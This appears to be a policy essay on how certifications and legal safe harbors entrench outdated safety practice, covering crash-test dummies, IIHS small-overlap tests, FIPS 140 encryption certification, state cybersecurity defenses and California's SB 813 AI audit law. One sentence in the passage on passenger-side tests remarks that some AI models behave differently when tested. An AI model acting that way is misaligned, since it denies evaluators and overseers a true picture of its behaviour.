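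The immunity in *Geier* probably did little to lock in outdated safety practices. In 1991, nine years before the ruling, Congress had ordered airbags for all new cars, so by the time Honda won immunity for leaving them out, carmakers no longer had that option.

### A dummy from the 1970s

The federal standard for frontal crashes, FMVSS 208, limits the forces that a crash test dummy may record. Regulations also specify the dummy, down to its engineering drawings. NHTSA first wrote a dummy into its rules in the 1970s, according to its *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026). General Motors developed a better one later that decade, the Hybrid III, which represents a man of average size. The agency accepted it in 1986 as an alternative to the older dummy and made it compulsory only in 1997.

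NHTSA added a small female dummy to the frontal standard in 2000. It represents a woman smaller than about 95 percent of women, and engineers designed it largely by scaling down the male dummy. NHTSA is still revising it, and the Federal Register's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy; Incorporation by Reference* (2025) changed the specifications for its chest jacket and spine box.

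The intended replacements are the THOR (Test Device for Human Occupant Restraint) dummies, which move more like a human body and carry more sensors. The Transportation Department expects the small female THOR to give better information about injuries to the brain, chest, abdomen, pelvis and lower legs.

| Dummy | What it represents | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid III | Average-sized man | Required in the frontal standard |
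| Hybrid III, small female | Small woman | Required in the frontal standard |
| THOR-50M | Average-sized man | Proposed in 2023, no final rule |
| THOR-05F | Small woman | Design published in November 2025, not yet in the rules |
| WorldSID-05F | Small woman, for side crashes | Chest and pelvis under redesign |

None of these dummies represents a woman of average size. NHTSA is studying whether it needs one.

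Adopting the THOR-50M dummy would take two steps. NHTSA (2023) proposed adding it to the agency's list of official dummies, and planned a separate proposal to let manufacturers choose it over the Hybrid III in the frontal standard. The agency revised the first proposal in *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; THOR 50th Percentile Adult Male Test Dummy* (2024) and was still taking comments in late 2026. *Humanetics Innovative Solutions Supports Finalization of THOR-50M Rulemaking* (Struck, 2026) reported in October that Humanetics, which makes crash dummies, supported a final rule. A month later the carmakers' trade association asked the agency to drop a "burdensome" face impact test for the dummy, according to Targeted News Service.

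Even a final rule might change little if THOR-50M is only an option. Manufacturers would pick whichever dummy made certification cheaper or easier, and most already own Hybrid IIIs and have designed their cars around them. The Hybrid III spent eleven years as an option before the agency retired its predecessor.

The female dummy is further behind. When it was released, Michigan Public's *Transportation Department endorses crash test dummy that more closely resembles women* (2025) reported that the Transportation Department would consider using it in the government's five-star ratings once a final rule was in place. NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* reported that it would likely be used in new-car testing in 2027 or 2028 at the earliest. That now looks optimistic, since PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026) reported that NHTSA proposed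 in August 2026 to delay its updated crashworthiness ratings by two years.

Congress could speed up the adoption of the new dummies by passing the *She DRIVES Act*, which would order the department to use them in its tests, with the first rule change due 15 days after enactment. According to LegisLetter's *Congress wants women in the crash test, not just men*, the bill was still on the Senate calendar in June 2026, where it had been since July 2025.

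### Why the dummy stayed

Some of the delay came from engineering. In rear-seat tests at 56 km/h, parts and sensors in the chest of the first THOR-05F broke, and data was lost. Engineers redesigned the chest, and the new version came through the same test undamaged. NHTSA then analyzed more than 570 tests, run at its own laboratory and three others, and found that the dummies gave consistent results. NHTSA still has to work out how each reading on the dummy corresponds to a human injury, by putting the dummy and donated female bodies through matching tests.

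A better male dummy, THOR-50M, has been ready for longer. Euro NCAP, the European consumer rating program, has used it in its main frontal test since 2020. In 2021, a House committee complained that NHTSA had been working on advanced dummies for almost 15 years.

The frontal standard discourages carmakers from switching to the THOR dummy on their own. They may test with any dummy they like, but the car must pass with the Hybrid III if the government checks it, so THOR tests are an added cost. This can't be the whole explanation, because the five-star ratings also still use Hybrid III dummies, and NHTSA can change that consumer program without amending the frontal standard. In the frontal rating test, the small female dummy rides in the passenger seat. NHTSA's *Roadmap for Mid-Term Potential Updates to NCAP Evaluations* lists moving it to the driver's seat as a planned change.

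The agency's limited capacity seems to matter more. According to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026), Congress ordered 22 rules from NHTSA between 2012 and 2015, and the agency had finished only six by 2022, all of them late. Its staff fell from 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. NHTSA's *Advanced Anthropomorphic Test Devices Development and Implementation Plan* (2024) lists nine stages that a new dummy must pass through between the first idea and full use. The plan also says that a computer model of the human body may now be the best tool for some purposes, so THOR could be out of date in some respects by the time the rules require it.

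### Injuries to women

Women are more likely than men to be hurt in comparable crashes. In a study that NHTSA released in 2026, women had a significantly higher risk in 26 percent of 150 statistical models, each covering a type of injury and crash. Chance would have produced only a few such results. For injuries of at least moderate severity in frontal crashes, women's risk was 46 percent higher overall and 128 percent higher for the foot and ankle. But most of the differences in side and rear crashes were not statistically significant, and neither were most of the differences in serious injuries, such as those to the head and chest.

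The gap between women's and men's risk of dying in a crash has shrunk. Among front-seat occupants in comparable crashes, women were 18.3 percent more likely than men to die in cars from model years 1960 to 2009, and 6.3 percent more likely in cars from 2010 to 2020. In the 2015 to 2020 models, they were 2.9 percent more likely to die. Carmakers narrowed the gap while certifying with Hybrid III dummies, which weakens the claim that the old dummies prevented progress for women. NHTSA attributes much of the improvement to seat belts that limit the load on the chest and airbags that inflate in two stages.

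The old dummies may still miss some of women's injury risk. Height had no significant effect on 86 percent of the injuries in NHTSA's study. If women were hurt more often only because they are smaller, height should have mattered more, so a dummy modeled on a scaled-down man probably represents them poorly. The largest remaining gap between women and men is in foot and ankle injuries, and the new female dummy should measure that part of the body better.

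A small whiplash experiment supports the same point for average-sized women. In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, Svensson (2026) simulated a 16 km/h rear impact with average female and male dummies in seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4. Real crashes had already shown that these seats protected women and men differently. The two dummies' responses differed noticeably, and Svensson concluded that results from one sex cannot predict the other's. Two seats are too few to show how large the problem is across all cars.

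### A test from outside the government

The biggest recent change in frontal crash protection came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. It has no legal power over carmakers, but it publishes ratings and gives awards that manufacturers use in advertising.

By 2012 nearly every new car did well in the existing frontal tests, yet more than 10,000 people a year were still dying in frontal crashes, the Institute's president, Adrian Lund, said in InvestorPlace's *Luxury Cars Don’t Score So Hot on New Frontal Crash Test*. Nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured someone in the front seats involved only a front corner of the car, according to Insurance Journal (2012). Cars absorb the energy of a crash mainly through strong beams toward the middle of the front end. A tree or pole that strikes outside those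 beams can push the wheel and door frame back into the driver's space.

The Institute's new small-overlap test reproduced this. In the test, a car going 40 miles per hour hits a five-foot-tall rigid barrier with only a quarter of its front end, on the driver's side. The Institute first tested 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars, all legally on sale. Claims Journal (2012) reported that the Acura TL and Volvo S60 rated good, the Infiniti G acceptable, four cars marginal, and the Mercedes-Benz C-Class, the Audi A4 and two Lexus models poor.

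Volvo had run similar tests of its own since the late 1980s, according to PropertyCasualty360's *IIHS Luxury Safety Test* (2012). Carmakers could therefore have discovered the danger and designed for it more than two decades before most of them acted. They had no immunity in those years, but the threat of lawsuits was evidently too weak to make them all follow Volvo, perhaps because a plaintiff has to prove that a different structure would have prevented a particular injury.

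Publicity worked much faster. Lund predicted in Michigan Public's *New crash test means getting IIHS "top safety pick" a lot harder* (2012) that most cars would need a redesign. According to the Institute, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models by 2016, and nearly three quarters of those models then earned a good rating.

### Strengthening the side that gets tested

Until 2016, IIHS had run the small-overlap test only on the driver's side. It then tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reported that only one performed at the level of a good rating.

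| SUV, all rated good on the driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | Good |
| Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable |
| Nissan Rogue, Subaru Forester | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 | Poor |

Purdue University's *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers* gives these results for each model. The RAV4 and the Rogue looked structurally different on each side, which suggests that their makers had reinforced the side facing the barrier. The other cars looked the same on both sides, but most protected the passenger less well than the driver, so nobody could have found the weakness by inspection. Mueller and Nolan (2016) set out the comparison for other engineers in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*.

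The manufacturers may not have meant to cheat. Reinforcing only one side costs less and adds less weight, and engineers with a deadline work on what the test measures. But the good rating had become a worse guide to the safety of the whole car because companies were trying to earn it. The problem is even harder with AI models, some of which behave differently when they are being tested.

The Institute responded by rating the passenger's side too, starting in 2017. In one later round, five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*.

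### Whether better ratings save lives

Designing to a test is useful if the test resembles real crashes. Institute researchers found that drivers of cars rated good in its older frontal test, in which 40 percent of the front end hits a barrier, were 46 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. Drivers of cars rated good in its original side test were 70 percent less likely to die in a crash on the driver's side than drivers of cars rated poor.

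The benefit from the small-overlap test appears much smaller, at roughly a tenth of frontal deaths. This is about what one should expect, because if a quarter of deadly frontal crashes are of this type, a car that prevented half of the deaths in them would cut frontal deaths by 12.5 percent (0.25 × 0.5). All these comparisons are between people who chose different cars. Researchers adjust for differences such as the driver's age and the car's weight, but cautious drivers may prefer highly rated cars.

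A test also loses its value once every car passes, because it no longer helps buyers identify safer cars or gives manufacturers a reason to improve. The Institute therefore made its side test harder, using a heavier barrier that hits the car at a higher speed. IIHS's *Few midsize cars excel in updated side crash test* (2022) reported that only the Subaru Outback earned a good rating among seven midsize cars, while two others were rated acceptable.

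NHTSA can also retire old tests, but it must ask for comments first. In the August 2026 notice, it proposed dropping a side airbag test because the procedure had not been shown to match real injuries. The Institute can act sooner because nobody goes out of compliance when it changes a test. If a car rated good last year gets a lower rating this year, its maker may still sell it and its owner may still drive it. A regulator that raised a legal minimum as abruptly would force cars off the market, so it has to give years of notice.

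However, NHTSA's choices and slow pace also limit outside testers, even though its rules do not bind them. The Institute designed a new kind of crash for its 2012 small-overlap test, but for the driver it relied on the male Hybrid III, a dummy that laboratories already owned and whose readings researchers already knew how to translate into injuries.

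## Certified encryption and state cybersecurity defenses

Carmakers can design around a better crash-test dummy than the one in the federal standard, but federal agencies can use only encryption products that the government has certified. Each certificate covers one version of one product, so a maker that repairs a flaw has to seek approval again. Since 2018 several states have tried a looser approach to data security, protecting companies from some lawsuits if they follow a recognized framework and keep up with its new editions.

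### What a certificate covers

A cryptographic module is the part of a product, in hardware or software, that encrypts data, creates keys and signs messages. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes FIPS 140, the federal standard for these modules. The maker hires an accredited private laboratory to test the module. In a process called validation, government reviewers then check the laboratory's report and issue a certificate, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016).

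Certification is narrow in scope. The certificate for the Go Cryptographic Module, a library for programs written in Go, lists the approved algorithms, applies only when the module runs in its approved mode, and expires on November 12, 2031. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) points out that a certificate applies to an exact firmware version and does not cover the application around the module or the people who handle the keys.

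FIPS 140 is a mandate for federal agencies rather than a safe harbor, and contracts extend it to many of their suppliers. NIST treats data protected by uncertified encryption as plain text. On that view, an agency stops encrypting its data when it replaces a certified module that has a known vulnerability with a repaired but uncertified version.

### Certified or safe

The conflict arises in five steps.

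1. A laboratory tests version 3.0 of a module, and the government certifies that version.
2. A researcher finds a flaw in version 3.0.
3. Within days, the maker releases version 3.1, which fixes the flaw.
4. The certificate does not cover version 3.1, so the maker takes the change to a laboratory and waits for the government to review the result.
5. Until the new certificate arrives, a buyer can run version 3.0, which has a certificate and a publicly known flaw, or version 3.1, which has neither.

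The fix itself makes version 3.0 more dangerous, because attackers can compare the two versions to find the flaw.

SafeLogic, which sells certified modules, says in *FedRAMP and FIPS 140 Compliance* that the wait for a security fix is months long. New modules can take much longer. Version 3.5 of OpenSSL, a free encryption library used across the internet, came out in April 2025 and was certified in November 2026, about 19 months later, according to Hurst's *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (2026). The Aegis Secure Key 3.0, an encrypted USB drive, had been in laboratory testing since November 8, 2024, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026), and its maker, Apricorn (2026), announced the certificate 22 months later, on September 10, 2026.

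Two products are too few to establish an average delay, and the government is not responsible for all of the delay. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, the reviewers, the laboratory or the manufacturer may have to act next. But a finished report still waits for a reviewer until "resources become available".

OpenSSL offers an unusually clean comparison between users who must follow a certification rule and users who don't, because the software was the same for both. Its 2025 release added post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers that could in principle break the encryption most of the internet relies on. Ordinary users could switch at once, but agencies and contractors that needed certified software had to wait another 19 months, then wait again for their suppliers to build the certified version into products.

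Certification can also introduce a flaw. In 2019 Yubico disclosed a weakness in the certified version of its YubiKey, a small device that proves a user's identity. 808bits traces the weakness to the self-tests that FIPS 140 requires, and notes that the consumer model was stronger. The tests left predictable data in the memory that supplied the device's random numbers. Each digital signature needs a fresh secret 256-bit number, and an attacker could know 80 of its bits in the first signature after the device powered up. Someone who collected enough of these signatures could work out the owner's private key.

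Yubico publicly disclosed the flaw in June 2019, about six weeks after the repaired firmware received its own certificate. Its customers therefore never faced the choice in step 5, but before the disclosure they were unknowingly using flawed keys.

Many buyers may want the certificate more than the configuration it describes. The 808bits article cites a sales engineer at a maker of hardware security modules, the specialized devices that store keys, who said that over 90 percent of customers who buy certified models switch the certified mode off. That is one salesperson's estimate, but it fits a market in which certification wins contracts.

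### FedRAMP's preference for patched software

Federal agencies must use certified encryption modules and patch known flaws, but sometimes they cannot do both. FedRAMP, the program that reviews the security of cloud services for these agencies, approved a policy on January 16, 2025 that generally gives priority to patching (FedRAMP, 2025).

FedRAMP's policy distinguishes two ways of keeping software current. A provider on a "validated module stream" installs only updates that already have a certificate. A provider on an "update stream" installs the latest version of a certified module whether or not the government has reviewed the changes. FedRAMP encourages the update stream. It requires providers to update promptly, even to an uncertified version, when doing so is feasible and would remove a known flaw.

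FedRAMP kept its certification requirement but changed the timing. Providers on an update stream must keep proof that each new major version was submitted for validation within six months of release. A provider using a module not derived from a certified one needs a written plan to replace it. The policy also allows for cases where the older, certified version is less risky, such as when other defenses already block the attack.

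One of FedRAMP's reasons is that keeping a module at its certified version often prevents updates to the software around it, so the operating system accumulates outdated components unrelated to encryption. Freezing one part of a system can therefore do more harm than any flaw in that part, and this applies well beyond encryption.

At least one supplier of encryption libraries, Bouncy Castle (2025), began offering an update stream that August and credited the policy. It told customers that patches were acceptable as long as the cryptographic functions stayed the same. FedRAMP goes further, generally preferring the update even when the tested functions have changed.

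FedRAMP has since moved further in the same direction. Its *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) requires providers to document whether their modules have certificates or come from update streams, with a grace period until June 1, 2027. Under the newer "20x" approval track, *Using Cryptographic Modules* drops the explicit requirement for certified modules or update streams in some cases. These rules cover only cloud services, so they don't help suppliers of other equipment to the military.

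### What happened to the older certificates

FIPS 140-3 is the current version of the standard, and the program began certifying modules under it in September 2020. NIST announced years ahead that certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, would all end on the same date. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that they moved to NIST's Historical List on September 21, 2026.

According to Allison's *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, NIST says agencies "should not include" historical modules in new purchases. The modules still work, and existing systems can keep them, which is a limited form of grandfathering. Allison warns defense contractors, however, that a historical certificate weakens their evidence in an audit.

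An end date at least keeps old approvals out of new purchases, but it retired sound modules along with poor ones and did not address a flaw discovered in 2023.

### Encrypted health records

The same standard appears in a true safe harbor for hospitals. A hospital that loses "unsecured" patient records must notify the patients and HHS, and the news media if the breach affects more than 500 residents of a state. Under a 2009 statute, HHS issues guidance on which methods make information secure, and a hospital that followed the guidance need not notify anyone unless the thief also got the key.

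For stored data, the 2009 guidance points to a 2007 NIST publication on encrypting laptops and other devices. For data in transit, it points to NIST guides on secure connections, or to other methods validated under FIPS 140-2. A hospital may encrypt in another way, but it then takes on the cost and embarrassment of a notice after every loss.

This safe harbor probably did a great deal of good. A hospital that has an encrypted laptop stolen loses only the hardware, but if the drive is unencrypted, it may have to send thousands of notification letters. The weakness is in the reference to FIPS 140-2, which names a specific edition of the standard, and the certificates issued under that edition are now historical. HHS cited most of the NIST guides without an edition, so those references could be read as meaning the current version. HHS is unlikely to penalize a hospital for using a module certified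 to the newer standard, but a cautious lawyer would still prefer the text to mention it.

### The December 2026 discoveries

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased AI models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics". A patch cannot fix that kind of flaw, so users have to move to a different method. The companies withheld their methods but said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

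Three days earlier, federal agencies had made a similar announcement, describing the discoveries as affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but not as an immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Nobody has publicly named the algorithms. It is also unclear whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

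The discoveries make a good test of how quickly people can replace a certified practice. These were the main deadlines in December 2026.

| Who | What changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for national security systems | New purchases must use quantum-resistant methods | January 1, 2027 |
| Google Chrome | Stops trusting website certificate authorities that use one common elliptic-curve key type | March 15, 2027 |
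| Anthropic and OpenAI | Finish moving their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Federal agencies | Complete the move, under an executive order | 2030, formerly 2035 |
| Users of NIST's standards generally | NIST disallows the older methods | After 2035, under review |

The companies that know most about the weaknesses plan to finish switching to quantum-resistant encryption years before the federal deadline. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the 2030 date came from an order earlier in the year. NIST published its final plan on October 27, disallowing the older methods after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). About five weeks later, on December 3, NIST (2026) called for an aggressive acceleration. *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agency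 will release a faster schedule for retiring the older methods.

Regulated users may be unable to move that fast. Hurst found that by December, only 23 of 854 records under FIPS 140-3 covered either of the two main post-quantum algorithms, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. If a maker submitted a new module now and waited as long as OpenSSL did, its certificate would arrive in July 2028. Buyers who can use one of the 23 don't face that wait. The supply is also growing quickly, as six of the eight software certificates for signatures came in November.

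Other obstacles would exist even without FIPS 140 certification. Hurst describes products whose encryption library is built into the program file, so only the manufacturer can update it. A new signature method is also useless until the other side of the connection can check it.

There is also a case against moving too fast toward a single replacement. In the same week, Anthropic published research that slightly weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack would almost certainly need a quantum computer and enormous computing power, and NIST remains confident in both algorithms. But NIST's Dustin Moody told Johnson that every round of its post-quantum evaluations had eliminated at least one algorithm because of newly found flaws. A rule that protected only today's best algorithm could soon be outdated like the rules it replaced, which is why security officials now stress the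 ability to swap methods easily.

### Ohio's defense for companies that follow a framework

Ohio tried to build updating into its safe harbor from the start. Its Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, gives a company an affirmative defense to tort claims that weak security led to a data breach. To qualify, the company must have a written cybersecurity program, follow it, and show that it "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework.

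The statute lists several frameworks, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, two NIST catalogs of security controls, the controls of the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, and the ISO 27000 family of international standards. Hospitals and banks can rely on the federal security rules that already apply to them. The payment card industry's standard counts only in combination with another framework. The requirements for a company's cybersecurity program depend on its size, its resources, and how sensitive its data is.

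When a framework's publisher issues a final revision, the company has one year to conform, so the legal standard changes with the framework, but after a delay. For example, NIST published version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework on February 26, 2024, so an Ohio company relying on it had until February 2025 to adopt the new version.

The year that companies get to adopt a revised framework is short compared with the time publishers take to revise one. NIST published version 2.0 of its framework almost six years after the previous edition, so a company could have kept its legal defense through 2023 with a program modeled on a 2018 document. The gap matters less for this framework than it would for a list of encryption products, because the framework mostly states outcomes, such as detecting unusual activity on a network, and leaves the methods open.

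Legal references that update automatically to the newest edition of a standard can also create conflicting requirements. NIST revised its controls for government contractors in May 2024. The Defense Department's contract terms would have adopted the new edition automatically, but the department told contractors to keep using the previous one. An Ohio defense contractor relying on those controls would have needed the new edition for the state's legal defense and the old one for its federal contracts.

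### What other states changed

Later laws vary both the protection and the conditions.

| State and year | What the company gets | Notable condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | A defense to the whole tort claim | Must prove it conformed to a framework |
| Utah, 2021 | A similar defense | Lost if the company knew of the threat and did not act in reasonable time |
| Connecticut, 2021 | No punitive damages | Six months to adopt a revision; no protection for gross negligence |
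| Iowa, 2023 | A defense like Ohio's | Must calculate the probable loss from a breach and spend at least that much on security |
| Tennessee, 2024 | No liability in class actions | No framework required; no protection for gross negligence |
| Texas, 2025 | No punitive damages | Only companies with fewer than 250 employees |

Utah's condition addresses outdated practice most directly. A company that learns of a danger its framework missed cannot ignore the danger and still rely on the framework. However, the condition depends on actual notice, so it could reward companies for leaving warnings unread, much as the bank transfer rule did in the Studco case.

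Texas's requirements depend on a company's size. Companies with fewer than 20 employees need only simple measures such as password policies and staff training. Those with 20 to 99 employees must meet a basic set of the Center for Internet Security's controls, and larger ones must follow a full framework. Companies generally get at least a year to adopt a revised standard. The requirements for the smallest companies don't refer to any outside document, so no publisher will update them, but the wording is loose enough for a court to expect better passwords in 2035 than in 2025. The AI law Texas passed in 2025 also includes a defense for following a framework.

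Texas courts award punitive damages only for conduct such as fraud, malice or gross negligence, so a careful small company gains little from the cybersecurity law. Its customers can still sue for their actual losses. The incentive is therefore weak, but the company also has little reason to keep an outdated practice.

Florida Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed a broader bill in 2024, objecting that protecting companies for merely substantial compliance would encourage them to do the minimum.

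### A defense that courts have hardly tested

In the eight years that Ohio's defense has existed, no defendant appears to have won a reported case using it or any of the laws modeled on it. That does not necessarily mean the defense is worthless.

An affirmative defense normally depends on facts, so a company can rarely use it to end a case at the start. To prove conformity, the company would have to let the other side's lawyers and experts examine its security program, and they would look for every missed patch. Most data-breach suits end before that point because the judge finds no sufficient injury or the parties settle. The defense also covers only tort claims, and plaintiffs routinely add claims for breach of contract.

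The phrase "reasonably conforms" further narrows the difference between the defense and ordinary negligence. A jury deciding whether a program reasonably conformed to a broad framework will hear much the same evidence as a jury deciding whether the company took reasonable care. The defense may still lower settlements, which are mostly confidential, and insurers may take it into account. If its effect is small, it probably has not locked in many outdated practices.

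### Who writes the next edition

A statute that cites a fixed edition of a standard becomes outdated, but one that automatically adopts each new edition raises a constitutional objection. State constitutions give the legislature the power to make law, and automatic adoption lets the private body that publishes the standard change the law without a legislative vote.

When a court strikes down a law for delegating too much power to a standards body, legislators can end up replacing it with a fixed reference that becomes outdated, as happened in Pennsylvania. A 1996 law told doctors to rate injured workers' impairments using the "most recent edition" of an American Medical Association guide, and a low rating could limit a worker's benefits. In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), the state's supreme court struck down the provision because the legislature had handed its authority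 to the association without setting any standards or limits. Legislators responded in 2018 by specifying the April 2009 printing of the guide. The association has since revised the guide, but the statute still uses the 2009 text.

Courts differ on how strictly they limit lawmakers' reliance on private groups. The Kansas Supreme Court upheld a reference to the same guide in 2021 by treating it as a starting point that doctors weigh with other medical evidence. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court allowed a private company to help calculate the charges that fund telephone subsidies because a federal agency made the final decision. The Texas Supreme Court was stricter in 1997, when it struck down the powers that legislators had given to a private foundation of cotton growers to fight boll weevils.

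Drafters of cybersecurity laws defend them mainly on the ground that their frameworks are optional. Ohio's act declares that it sets no minimum standard and creates no liability for companies that ignore it, so a new edition imposes no duty on anyone. Listing several frameworks also keeps any single publisher from controlling the law, and the phrase "reasonably conforms" lets a court decide whether a company's program is close enough to a framework. The grace period gives legislators a chance to reject a revision before it takes effect. Where a state has a capable agency, the legislature can let the agency approve each edition by notice, as the FAA does with standards for small airplanes.

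The argument from choice is good for the company but weaker for the customers whose records it lost, because they chose neither the framework nor its publisher, and a new edition could determine whether their claim survives. Under Texas's law they would lose only punitive damages, but under Ohio's they could lose the whole tort claim.

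## American AI laws that reward following a framework

Several states have tried to model AI laws on the cybersecurity defenses, giving some legal protection to companies that follow a recognized framework. So far the protection is limited. California's bill originally offered nearly complete protection from injury claims, but the final law offers only one sentence about evidence. Colorado repealed its defense before it took effect, and the Texas defense applies only to actions brought by the state's attorney general. Other bills would go much further, and the debate over California's bill shows how companies, consumer lawyers and legislators expect such protection to affect safety practice.

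### California's certificate

As state senator Jerry McNerney first wrote it, SB 813 would have let private organizations decide which AI products could escape most lawsuits. Fathom, the group that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of those organizations. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the version of March 2025 would have worked like this:

1. A private organization sends the attorney general a plan for auditing and certifying AI models and applications.
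2. The attorney general, who may not change the plan, designates the organization as a certifier for three years.
3. The certifier examines a product against its own standards and certifies it.
4. If the product later injures someone, the certificate defeats the claim unless the misconduct was intentional.

The defense covered the developer, the company that deployed the product and the person using it. The committee's staff imagined a company that notices serious problems in certified self-driving software and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer.

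McNerney's bill anticipated outdated methods. The attorney general could revoke a designation early if technology had made the certifier's methods obsolete, and each certifier had to specify which changes to a model would require a new certificate. HIPAA's list of identifiers has no such safeguards. But injured people could not use these safeguards in court, because the defense depended only on whether the product held a certificate on the day of the injury. A plaintiff who proved that the certifier's tests no longer detected the danger would still have lost. The committee also found that the attorney general had little information beyond the certifier's annual report and its audit of itself.

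The committee objected mainly to the incentives. A certified developer would have little economic reason to look for new risks, which would encourage a "check-the-box" approach. A company using a certified product would be legally safer not examining it, because what it learned might make a later injury look intentional. Banks have the same reason to leave their mismatch warnings unread. Certifiers might also lower their standards to compete for clients.

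Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, pointed out that courts could already consider whether a company had followed a good standard. If so, the defense would matter most when the standard was bad. This argument is strong, but it leaves out the value of certainty to a careful company that fears an unpredictable jury. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they doubted that traditional agencies could keep up with AI and thought independent experts could.

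The committee approved the bill 10 to 0 on April 29, 2025, after McNerney agreed to weaken it. A certified developer would get only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, and companies that deployed the product would get no presumption. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, possibly including evidence that a test was out of date. Since plaintiffs in negligence cases must already present evidence of carelessness, the presumption may not have protected developers much. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned that it could still make trials more complex, at a staff cost of about $10,500 per court day.

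By January 2026, the bill no longer included the presumption. It instead proposed a state commission to designate the private organizations, now called independent verification organizations. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that the new framework "lacks clear incentives", according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

That summer's version required the commission to publish two levels of standards, one for legal compliance and one for safety beyond it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records two changes from July. The commission would review its work "regularly" instead of at least once a year, to avoid constant review as its standards multiplied, and courts would treat an audit as relevant evidence. In late August legislators removed the commission and the state standards, and Governor Gavin Newsom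 signed the remaining bill on September 9, 2026.

### What California enacted

The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating verification organizations. Applicants must list the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. Once designated, they must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of their standards and methods. No company has to hire a verification organization. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* says the framework is voluntary and takes effect on January 1.

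In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that someone performed an audit under a standard identified through the law is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This treats the audit as evidence of care, the weakest device on the earlier ranking. The clause mostly restates the ordinary negligence rule, though it should stop a judge from excluding the audit as irrelevant. It is not limited to defendants, so an injured person could presumably point to an audit whose warnings the company ignored.

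The agency must regularly review its criteria for choosing auditors and revise them to reflect new technology and emerging best practices. The auditors remain responsible for their own tests, which could become outdated while the criteria stay current. Because an audit is only evidence, the opposing party can tell the jury that the test was old.

### The objection that the law came too early

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, still opposed the bill after the August changes. In its letter to McNerney, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), the group argued that AI auditing was too young for a state program, which would risk "prematurely privileging particular methodologies, benchmarks, or approaches". The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI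 safety* raised a similar concern about the bill's earlier version, which included certifiers.

The history of aircraft approval makes it plausible that once the agency has accepted the first applicant's benchmarks, the next applicant will find it easiest to propose the same ones. California has limited this danger by letting each organization choose its methods and by giving audits little legal weight, so a company that prefers a newer test loses almost no advantage in court.

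The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill for leaving technical requirements out of the statute, where they might become obsolete before anyone applied them. It expected the commission of experts to keep the auditors' standards current. The August amendments deleted that commission but kept the auditors.

The Business Software Alliance would have preferred that established international bodies write the standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has already published more than 20 AI standards with its partner organization. The California Chamber of Commerce, which also favored these bodies, noted that they bring together thousands of experts "over many years". That process may produce better standards than a state agency could, but it is too slow for tests that become outdated within months.

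The trade group also predicted that companies would buy "voluntary" audits to protect themselves in court, and it asked for a sentence preventing plaintiffs from using the lack of an audit to prove negligence. Legislators did not add one, although under the law, failing to follow a standard cannot by itself create liability. The group also noted that the bill had no clear process for "identifying" a standard. A court in 2031 might therefore struggle to decide whether an audit under a 2027 edition still counts.

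### Colorado's unused defense

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, which help make important decisions such as who gets a job or a loan. It offered an affirmative defense to a company that discovered and cured its own violation through user feedback, red-teaming or an internal review. To qualify, the company also had to comply with the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization. It could instead follow a comparable recognized framework or one the attorney general designated.

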